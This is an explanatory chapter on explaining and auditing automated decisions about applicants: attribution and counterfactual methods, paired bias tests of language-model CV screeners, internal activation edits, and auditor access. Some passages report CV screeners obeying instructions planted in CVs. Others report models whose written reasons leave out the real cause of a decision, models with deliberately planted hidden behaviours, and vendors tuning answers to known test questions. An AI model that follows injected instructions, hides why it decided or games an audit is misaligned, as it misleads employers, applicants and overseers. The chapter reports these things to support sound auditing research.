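Suppose a lender's model uses income and debt to score applicants from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.50, and one applicant scores 0.20. To isolate her income, the software keeps it fixed, substitutes the debts of many other applicants, and averages the resulting scores, which gives 0.40. Keeping her debt fixed and substituting other applicants' incomes gives 0.45. Her income and debt together give her actual score of 0.20.

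The effect of each input depends on which one the software adds first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The two attributions add up to −0.30, which is exactly the gap between her score and the average. For a model with n inputs, the attribution for input i is

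φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S are fixed at the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the average score from adding i to S. The sum runs over every possible S. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations of fixed and varying inputs, so most software samples the combinations or uses shortcuts.

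The rule is attractive because the attributions always add up to the full difference and an input that never affects the score gets zero. For an additive model, each attribution is the applicant's points for that input minus the average for that input, so the −12 for income in the scorecard's last column is also its Shapley value.

Applicants can easily misread the −0.175 for income, though, as meaning that a typical income would have raised her score by 0.175. With her own debt and other people's incomes, the average score is 0.45, which is 0.25 higher than hers. The two figures differ because low income and high debt lower the score more in combination than their separate effects add up to. Low income alone takes off 0.10 and high debt alone takes off 0.05. The combination takes off another 0.15, which the method splits equally between them, so income is assigned 0.10 plus 0.075.

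The averages can also include people who are very unlikely to exist, such as someone with the applicant's low income and a surgeon's mortgage. The training data may contain no such cases, so the model's scores for them mean little. Some versions avoid this by averaging only over people who resemble the applicant, but they can then give weight to an unused input because it is correlated with one the model uses.

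An accurate attribution can still fail to reveal a fault in the model. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, it would show that asthma lowered the score, but not that the model learned this pattern because asthma patients had received intensive care.

### "With this income, you would have been accepted"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2018 as a way to give people reasons without opening the model. The Court of Justice's remark about showing how different data would have changed the result points to the same idea. If x is the applicant's data, f(x) her score and t the threshold, the software looks for the nearest alternative x′ that would pass:

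minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

The function d measures how large a change is, and someone has to decide whether £5,000 more income is a larger change than £2,000 less debt. Several explanations may be true at once. The applicant with 85 points might reach 100 by paying off most of her debt, by earning above a certain level, or by staying at her address for ten years. Telling her only the last of these would be accurate but not very helpful, so the lender should offer more than one option and prefer those she can act on.

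Even a true counterfactual can mislead her about what will happen next. Suppose she takes a better-paid job in another town. She gains 15 points for income but loses the 10 points she had for time at her address, which falls to zero. Her score is now 85 + 15 − 10 = 90, and the lender refuses her again. The lender may also have raised the threshold or replaced the model since she first applied. The lender could avoid this second problem by promising to honour what it told her for, say, six months.

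A more serious weakness is that a counterfactual can leave out the fact an applicant would object to. The lender's model described earlier took 20 points from everyone in the northern district, where most residents belonged to a minority. A northern applicant with 105 points before that deduction ends up with 85. Her letter correctly states that she would have passed with less debt. She would also have passed if she had lived in the south, but the letter can leave this out because the software searches for changes she can make.

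*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to have grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The northern applicant's letter does not meet that standard, because "I could have had less debt" is not grounds for an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the right to an explanation extends beyond the usual tools to any evidence that helps people understand how the decision was made. For her, that evidence might be the refusal rates in the two districts. The paper accepts that answering everyone who sends in further information could be expensive, but questions whether an organisation that cannot support appeals should automate the decision at all.

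The simplest evidence, the recorded data itself, is often the most useful. If the letter includes the income on record, an applicant can see that the lender has left off a zero. No attribution or counterfactual would reveal that error, because both are calculated as if the recorded data were correct.

### How the tools have done in tests

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised an early test for saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a model. They replaced the numbers an image model had learned with random ones, one layer at a time. A map that reflects what the model learned should then change completely. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same map as before, so their maps mostly showed the outlines in the picture. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps that failed had looked convincing, which is a good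 reason not to judge an explanation by whether it seems sensible.

Methods that pass such checks can still give conflicting explanations. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, partly on the COMPAS data and a set of German credit records, and found that they often differed on which inputs mattered most and even on whether an input raised or lowered the score. Data scientists told the researchers that they regularly ran into such conflicts, and many resolved them by choosing the method they preferred.

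Some disagreement between explanation methods is legitimate because they measure different things. If a model treats all incomes below £25,000 alike, a method that measures the effect of a tiny change will assign zero to an income of £20,000. The Shapley method compares that income with everyone else's and may assign it a large negative value. A lender still misleads the applicant if it tries several methods and reports whichever looks best.

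A developer mainly wants to know whether the tools expose faults that nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models, including some that read X-rays, to rely on a planted clue such as a small tag or a blurred background. The tools could help confirm the fault when people knew what to look for, but were much less useful when they didn't, especially for the blur, which does not show up as a distinct object. Some tools also pointed to the clue in models that had not learned to use it.

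Better software will probably not remove the problem entirely. In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some basic tasks, like telling whether a small increase in an input would raise the score. This doesn't rule out every use of SHAP, but a developer who wants to know what happens when income rises should raise the income and run the model again.

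Tests with people have been no more encouraging. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Good model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Good model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
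| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on. For the biased model, some highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, but clinicians mostly followed the model anyway. The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points the clinicians had lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

More recent interfaces have not solved this. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had people decide on loan applications with advice from a model. Some could consult a dashboard of explanations, and others could question a chat assistant about the advice. Both groups relied on the model too much, and a more fluent assistant built on a language model made the problem worse. Conversational explanations seem to increase people's confidence more than their understanding. The participants were not professional lenders, who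 might be more sceptical, and how caseworkers use scores in practice needs separate testing.

Critics in 2026 have turned to the gap between these tools and the legal rights they are supposed to satisfy. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that research meant to connect the law with explanation tools mostly fails to. It also reports that the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. This is to be expected, because the software calculates an attribution from the model and its inputs, and neither contains the fact needed to judge the decision, such as whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

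A vendor can also deliberately make explanations misrepresent its model, so an auditor should not rely on explanations that the vendor alone produces.

### Writing a letter that the applicant can check

For the finance applicant who scored 52, the employer could write something like this:

> Software scored your application 52. We read only applications that scored 60 or more, so nobody has read yours. The two things that lowered your score most, compared with people who just passed, were a 14-month gap between jobs and the lack of a bookkeeping certificate. Our records show that your last job ended in March 2025. If that is wrong, or if you would like a recruiter to read your application, you can write to the address below by 30 January. The recruiter can put you forward whatever your score.

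The letter is short because the applicant does not need a chart of forty attributions. It tells her which group she was compared with, a fact she can correct, and who has the power to change the result. It is awkward for the employer to send because it discloses that nobody read her application. An employer that is unwilling to send such a letter should probably change the process.

The employer should check the reasons in its rejection letters before relying on them. It can take 200 rejected applications, change only the facts named in each letter, and run them through the model again. If removing a gap between jobs barely changes the scores, the letters that cite the gap are wrong, whatever the attribution software reported. If the employer offers counterfactuals, it can also count how many people succeed when they reapply after making the suggested change.

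The employer can copy the planted-clue experiment to test whether its explanation tool can expose a fault that nobody suspects. The vendor trains a spare copy of the model with a deliberately bad rule, such as a deduction for one postcode, and gives reviewers who don't know the rule a day to find it with the tool. If they can't, their failure to find anything wrong with the real model is weak evidence that it is sound.

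## Testing language models that screen people and looking inside them

Most tools for explaining a score assume that the model has a fixed list of inputs. A general-purpose language model that reads CVs or case files has none, because any word in the file or the instructions can affect the result. If the hypothetical employer's vendor rebuilds its product on such a model, the employer needs other tests.

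### What changes when the input is text

An auditor can change the fields of an application form one at a time, but a CV also contains hobbies, colleges, spelling mistakes and sometimes sentences addressed to the software. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, as CV screeners for 14 jobs. Without safeguards, the models followed instructions planted in CVs up to about 96% of the time. Clear rules and a marked boundary between the CV and the employer's instructions cut this to below 6%.

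The result also depends on whether the model is asked for a score or a yes or no. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a CV for a software job. One model's average score for the CV fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, but it still shortlisted the CV every time they asked for a yes or no. The score that best matched a "yes" ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for two others, so an employer that shortlists at 60 can't keep that threshold when the vendor changes the underlying model.

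The model can also write a reason for each decision, but that reason is more generated text. It may sound like an explanation of the score without describing how the model reached it.

### The paired test

The main way to test such a product for discrimination is to give it the same application twice with a different name. Social scientists have long tested human employers like this. For the employer's finance jobs, the steps would be:

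1. Take several hundred past applications, including plenty near the threshold, where a small effect can change the result.
2. Make two copies of each that differ only in a signal of group, such as the name, pronouns and email address. Use many names per group, since any one name may also suggest an age or a social class.
3. Check that the signal works by asking the model, separately, to guess each applicant's race and sex.
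4. Score every copy on its own, using the vendor's real instructions and the version that will score real applicants.
5. Score some identical copies twice, to learn how often the result changes by chance.
6. Compare the two results within each pair.

Suppose 400 pairs give these results:

| | Passes with a Black-associated name | Fails with a Black-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with a White-associated name | 150 | 30 |
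| Fails with a White-associated name | 12 | 208 |

Only the 42 pairs with different results carry information about the name. The gap in pass rates is (30 − 12) ÷ 400 = 4.5 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it, with *b* and *c* standing for the two kinds of mismatch:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 17² ÷ 42 ≈ 6.9

A value above 3.84 would occur less than about 5% of the time if the name made no difference on average, so the gap is probably real. The impact ratio is 40.5% ÷ 45% = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The paired test can detect a smaller effect because both groups have identical qualifications.

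An employer has to test many pairs to detect a small gap. If 5% of pairs had mismatched results, the employer would have to test about 2,100 pairs before a gap of one percentage point brought the test statistic to 3.84.

The average can also hide effects on individuals. If the mismatches had split evenly, 21 in each direction, the gap would be zero even though 42 applications had different results under different names. Step 5 shows how many of those mismatches the software would have produced anyway.

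Scoring each copy separately also avoids the distortions that can arise when auditors show the model two CVs together and ask which is better. The order can matter more than the name. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. In an audit covering hiring, lending and medical triage, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that coming first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that forcing models to choose produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which most of them then did at least 94% of the time.

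### What paired tests have found

In an early test, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain CVs and interview videos from 801 applicants for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the real files from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, less often if a 4 was enough, and about as often if a 3 was. These results could not distinguish bias from real differences between the applicants.

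They then made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. When they asked the models to identify the race and sex, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The differences were smaller for Mistral's models. GPT-3.5 still showed this pattern when the researchers told it to follow anti-discrimination rules, and when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

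The size and direction of such gaps can change when a laboratory releases a new model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White-associated names 2.12 points more often. None of the newer models significantly favoured those candidates, and nine favoured candidates with Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-associated names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gap. A vendor that switches between these models without notice could therefore reverse the bias, so the employer should repeat the paired test after every update.

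In a test published in November 2026, Roy and colleagues found no overall difference in scores between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other Indian surnames, but some individual scores differed. With a full set of qualifications, "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" both scored 85 for an IT job. After the researchers removed two qualifications from each CV, one scored 55 and the other 78. They picked out such cases after the test, and other cases favoured the disadvantaged group, so the examples show unstable scoring more than prejudice against one group.

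In another study from that month, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked beyond hiring. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views and choose between two actions in everyday situations, and found 506 situations in which the choices differed by group. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels, such as an online portal, 39.9% of the time when they had the choice, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. The researchers searched for differences and regenerated scenarios that showed none, so the total doesn't measure how common such bias is. The study also tested how a model acts when it plays a person, which may differ from how it scores people.

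Its more useful finding for an employer is how 500 members of the public judged which cases most needed review. Some objected to stereotypes, but others accepted a gap because it matched what they already believed about the group. When female characters were quicker to sound an alarm at a stranger, one participant called the portrayal overly fearful and another called it realistic. If an employer asks its recruiters whether a gap "makes sense", they may also rely on what they already believe, which is another reason to set the limit in advance.

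### Why a clean result may not last

A model can pass a paired test with a short, simple prompt and fail it with the prompt the employer uses. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed this for commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3).

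The models read real CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest set out fair hiring principles over several paragraphs. Two of the warnings explicitly prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

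With a simple prompt, the warnings seemed to work, and the racial gap was under 2 points for the open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four warnings, the gaps reached 12 points across all the tests, and they consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

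No simple change to the prompt fixed this reliably. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap with Meta's text, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

The direction of the gap also varies. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the job advertisement instead. Six small open-weight models gave women lower recommendation scores when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and gave non-White candidates lower scores when it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's sex or race outright, which real CVs seldom do, and this label produced most of the effect.

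The choice of prompt can determine whether an audit reports a problem. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, tested one model's writing for stereotypes about men and women of two religions. The rate of stereotyped language was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, but below 5% for all four when it wrote a personnel memo. They want every fairness report to state the prompts, the settings, the number of repetitions and how the tester counted refusals. The employer can ask its vendor for these details, and should run its own paired test with the full production prompt and its real job advertisements.

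### Reasons that leave out the cause

Reading the model's explanations is a poor substitute for this test. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second model to search the commercial models' reasoning in conditions where the decisions differed by group, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns, and again found no such mention.

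One pair of CVs differed only in the name and pronouns. The model accepted "Tamika Williams" and gave as the reason that her government experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker" and gave as one reason that his background was mostly in government and the military. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to object.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that affect a model's decisions but that the model rarely or never mentions. One language model reads a few sample applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision. Another writes paired versions with and without each factor, and the software applies McNemar's test to the decisions of the model being tested. The software reports a factor if adding or removing it changes decisions but the tested model cites it in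 no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The method found factors that few auditors would have listed. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often than less formal ones with the same finances. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing it changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned race in its reasoning, but Arcuschin and colleagues think it still had underlying biases.

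To check the method, researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular traits, and the method found 34 of the 40 biases. It can't find a factor that the first model never suggests, so an employer could add suggestions from its recruiters and rejected applicants. Some of the factors it finds may be legitimate.

### Finding race or gender inside a model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the model's internal workings. A language model represents each word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its layers. Many concepts correspond to a consistent pattern across these numbers, which researchers call a direction.

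To find a direction for race, the researchers ran each model on short invented scenarios, some about people with Black-associated names and others about people with White-associated names. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the direction, and any later activation can be measured by its position along it. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

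The edit moves every reading to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to a length of one, ⟨v, u⟩ is the reading along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the average reading is 6 for White-associated names and 2 for Black-associated names, so the midpoint is 4. If part of a CV gives a reading of 5.5, the edit subtracts 1.5 along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this at every layer and for every piece of text. They also adjusted the direction for how much each number in the activation normally varies, because cruder edits left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

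The edit cut the gaps to under 1 point in most of the realistic tests and to under 2.5 points in all of them. The researchers also took anonymised CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too, although the researchers had built the direction from names in unrelated scenarios.

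The side effects varied by model. MMLU is a general test of knowledge. The last two columns show the share of candidates accepted with a realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
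| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With simple prompts, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the table mainly to correcting bias, but that is hard to accept for Gemma 3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising the acceptance rate of White applicants to that of Black applicants would lift the average by only half the gap between them, and no racial gap in these tests was large enough to explain such a rise. The edit probably also changed how strict the model was. An employer using an edited model would have to set its threshold again and recheck whether the model picked good candidates.

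### What an internal edit can establish

Finding a direction for race shows only that the model represents race. A model may represent "Tamika" as probably a Black woman's name without using that information in its decision. The edit is stronger evidence, because if changing the reading along the direction shrinks the gap, something along that direction was affecting decisions. The result with colleges makes it more likely that the model was using race and not a quirk of the chosen names.

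The edit doesn't show that the auditor has found every source of bias. Small gaps remained afterwards, and the model may also store information about race in ways that a single direction doesn't capture. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, and only for IT jobs without detailed job descriptions. Removing their directions probably wouldn't reduce bias against older or disabled applicants. It probably also wouldn't help someone the model marks down for a career break, unless the model treats the break as a sign of gender.

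Auditors would also like to predict from a model's internals which prompts will cause problems. Karvonen and Marks found hints that models with more internal features related to race or gender show larger gaps, but they studied few models, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias warnings would fail gave inconsistent results. For now, an auditor who edits a model has to repeat the paired tests to find out what the edit did.

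### Whether internal tools help auditors find unknown faults

Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for, but auditors often don't. To study that situation, researchers again plant faults, this time in language models, and ask an auditor, usually another language model, to find them.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An automated auditor that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many different openings of text, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hurt with others. One that pushed models towards "honesty" lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have.

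The auditor also overlooked useful evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to features about programming tasks, which were directly related to the hidden fault, but the auditor kept asking generic questions and missed the fault.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when access to a model's internals helps an auditor predict its decisions. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules, such as when to buy a car, and gave the auditor ten examples of each model's decisions. When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that trace how each input affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Internal tools are therefore most useful when a model's written reasons can't be trusted, as with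 the CV screeners, but the improvement was small even for these simple rules.

The closest test to decisions about people is medical. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to choose lower doses for Asian patients, more aggressive treatment for young ones, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. An automated auditor saw ten biased answers and then investigated. All three internal tools helped it identify the racial bias, but altering activations made it worse at identifying the age bias. The auditor did best when a model's written reasoning revealed the bias.

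Researchers planted all these faults, usually through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a bias absorbed from ordinary text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted faults also help with naturally occurring ones. If an internal audit finds a fault, the employer can confirm it with a paired test. Here too, finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no faults, since the best auditor in AuditBench missed about two in five of the planted behaviours.

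An employer whose product runs on a closed model can't do this internal work itself, because the activations stay on the laboratory's computers. Karvonen and Marks edited only the open-weight models for the same reason. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (2026) notes that commercial clinical models, too, are often available only through an interface that returns predictions. The employer can still run paired tests through such an interface if the contract allows it. For internal tests, it has to persuade the laboratory to run them or admit an auditor, or else choose a product built on an open-weight model. If the vendor has licensed a model other than Mistral, a successful edit of Mistral is not evidence about that model.

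## Choosing the auditor and the access the auditor gets

Few employers can run every test themselves on a model they buy. If they bring in an outside auditor, the result depends on what the vendor and the employer let the auditor see, which questions the contract covers and who can block publication. Two competent auditors can therefore reach different conclusions about the same screening model without either making a mistake.

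### Insiders, hired firms and uninvited outsiders

| Auditor | What they can usually see | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own staff | Its code, records and colleagues | The organisation | The organisation |
| A hired firm or university | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the organisation under audit | Depends on the contract |
| Journalists, researchers and campaigners without permission | The product's outputs and public documents | Their own employer or a funder | They do, within the law |

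Internal auditors can see more of a model than outside auditors can, and see it earlier. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that outside auditors often see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and earlier versions as trade secrets. Outside auditors also tend to arrive after release, when the product has already affected people, while an internal team can find a fault in time to cancel the launch.

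When an employer buys its model from a vendor, neither company's internal auditors can examine the whole decision system, because the vendor's auditors can't question the recruiters and the employer's auditors can't inspect the model's internals.

Auditors working without a company's invitation see the least of its system but have the most freedom to embarrass it. Gender Shades and Privacy International's tests of recruitment platforms were both uninvited audits. Such work can be legally risky. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing Work* that collecting data from a platform with automated tools may breach its terms of service, and that US anti-hacking law leaves it unclear which methods count as authorised.

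Hired auditors fall between insiders and outsiders, and their position depends almost entirely on the contract. It can give them both an insider's access and an outsider's right to publish, or neither.

### The five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for auditing a product before release. The last column applies it to the invented vendor's screening model.

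| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should meet | Product requirements and statement of principles, from the product team; ethical review and social impact assessment, from the auditors | Ranks warehouse applications; an error can cost someone an interview |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; system overview; interview findings | Who chose recruiters' invitations as the label, and why? |
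| Collecting artifacts | Gather the existing records and look for gaps | Checklist, from the auditors; model card and datasheet, from the product team | No test results by ethnicity or disability |
| Testing | Try inputs likely to make the product fail, and rank the risks | Test results; risk chart | Misses 30% of the women over 50 whom recruiters invited |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to change | Final risk analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report | Retrain before release, or don't release |

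The list of possible failures comes from aerospace, where engineers call it a failure modes and effects analysis. For each way the product could fail, the team records the consequences and how urgently the failure needs attention. For the screening model, the team might record that the software can't read a scanned CV, so the applicant scores zero and no recruiter sees the application. The testers would then try some scanned CVs. The risk chart combines how likely each failure is with how much harm it would do, and the team uses the chart to decide what to fix first.

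The design history file, borrowed from medical device makers, collects the documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. That would be useful to the vendor's successors and to a court.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Its auditors find that it works less well for some groups, but the company could still launch it after retraining the model and making the feature optional. The other predicts child abuse. A missed case could leave a child in danger, and a false alarm could separate a family that would have recovered, so the company might delay or cancel the project. Invented examples don't show how often such an audit would stop a launch that managers wanted.

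The procedure also sets no standard for passing. If auditors find unequal error rates, it gives no limit on how large the difference can be. Raji and colleagues say only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become reputation management. A company can reduce that risk by having the auditors report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and by requiring any manager who overrules them to give written reasons.

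### Checking claims against fixed criteria

An outsider who reads "the audit found no significant concerns" can't tell what the auditor would have counted as a concern. Financial auditors avoid this problem by checking a company's accounts against published standards. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose doing the same for models. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor decides whether a system complies with a particular law or standard, using public criteria specific enough to be clearly met or not met.

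The auditor first learns how the system works and what the organisation has already tested. The organisation then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor checks that it is true, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

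Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under New York City's Local Law 144. Eight concern the comparison of groups, such as whether the organisation has defined the dataset and justified what it counts as a good outcome for an applicant. Three require that someone with enough influence to change the product be accountable for the risk of bias. The other three require an assessment of that risk. The law requires only the comparison of groups, but a risk assessment can show that the comparison measures the wrong thing. For example, if recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page of results, the auditor should check who appears on that page as well as who got a passing score.

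None of the 14 sets a minimum impact ratio, because the law doesn't. The invented employer's ratio of 0.60 for finance jobs would not by itself fail the audit if the employer calculated and disclosed it properly. A certificate would show that the employer had measured the gap competently, but many applicants would take it to mean that the model was fair.

Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to verify an organisation's own tests instead of running new ones. They argue that this costs less when an organisation has dozens of models, and that auditors who run the tests themselves are poorly placed to judge whether those tests were rigorous. They accept that this approach risks rubber-stamping. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to recalculate the most important figures from the raw records. For example, an auditor who has the records can recalculate the impact ratio for 400 finance applicants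 in minutes.

Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, so they have both practical experience and a commercial interest. They acknowledge that an organisation can look for whichever auditor is most likely to approve its system, which accountants call opinion shopping, and that an auditor with strict independence rules may lose business to one without them. Financial auditing has regulators and long-established rules to restrain this, but they found no comparable safeguards for audits of models and no agreed definition of what it means to pass.

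### What each level of access can reveal

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and retrain a copy. They use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to documents, data, code and help from staff.

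| Access | A question it can help answer about the screening model | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the score change when only the name changes? | Why does it change? |
| White-box | Does the gap shrink when the auditor alters how the model represents race? | Did the vendor know about the gap before release? |
| Documents and staff | What is the target label, who chose it, and what did earlier tests find? | Does the version in use today behave as the documents describe? |

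Intermediate levels of access are called grey-box. For example, an auditor might see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. That would show whether a rejected applicant came close to a "yes", though not why.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It gives direct evidence about the system, and an auditor can use it to test situations that haven't arisen yet, such as an applicant with an unusual career. It works on any kind of model and exposes fewer of the vendor's secrets than stronger access does. Documents can't replace it, because a vendor may unintentionally describe a model inaccurately.

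Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but far from sufficient. No auditor can try every possible CV, so rare failures are easy to miss. An auditor who can only query the system also can't separate the model from any filters around it, and may credit the model with caution that comes from a filter the vendor could later remove. A vendor that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

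Much of the paper's evidence for white-box access concerns attacks on image classifiers and chatbots, where the model's internals help researchers find inputs that make it misbehave. That evidence is less relevant to a screening model that scores ordinary application forms. The employer mostly lacks information about the label, the training data and the tests the vendor ran, so its auditor would probably learn more from a week with the vendor's documents and engineers than from a copy of the model. Access to the model matters more if the product runs on a language model, because its written reasons can leave out the real cause of a decision.

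In that case a laboratory may control the access. As of January 2024, the outside audits of leading models that Casper and colleagues knew of had involved only black-box access and limited documents. Such audits also often have other aims, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, so, like system cards, they are little help to an employer.

To learn what recruiters do with the scores, the auditor needs the employer's logs and interviews with its staff, and the employer can provide both without asking the vendor.

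### Secrecy, security and privacy

Vendors have real reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a leaked model or learn the method behind it, and someone could misuse a powerful one. The training records also describe people, most of whom never expected an auditor to read their applications.

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The auditor sends analyses to the vendor's computers, which run them on the model and return the results, so the model never leaves. The auditor can prepare the analyses on a mock version of the model and data.
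- **Physical.** The auditor works on the vendor's premises. Inspectors of nuclear facilities already do this; the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them.
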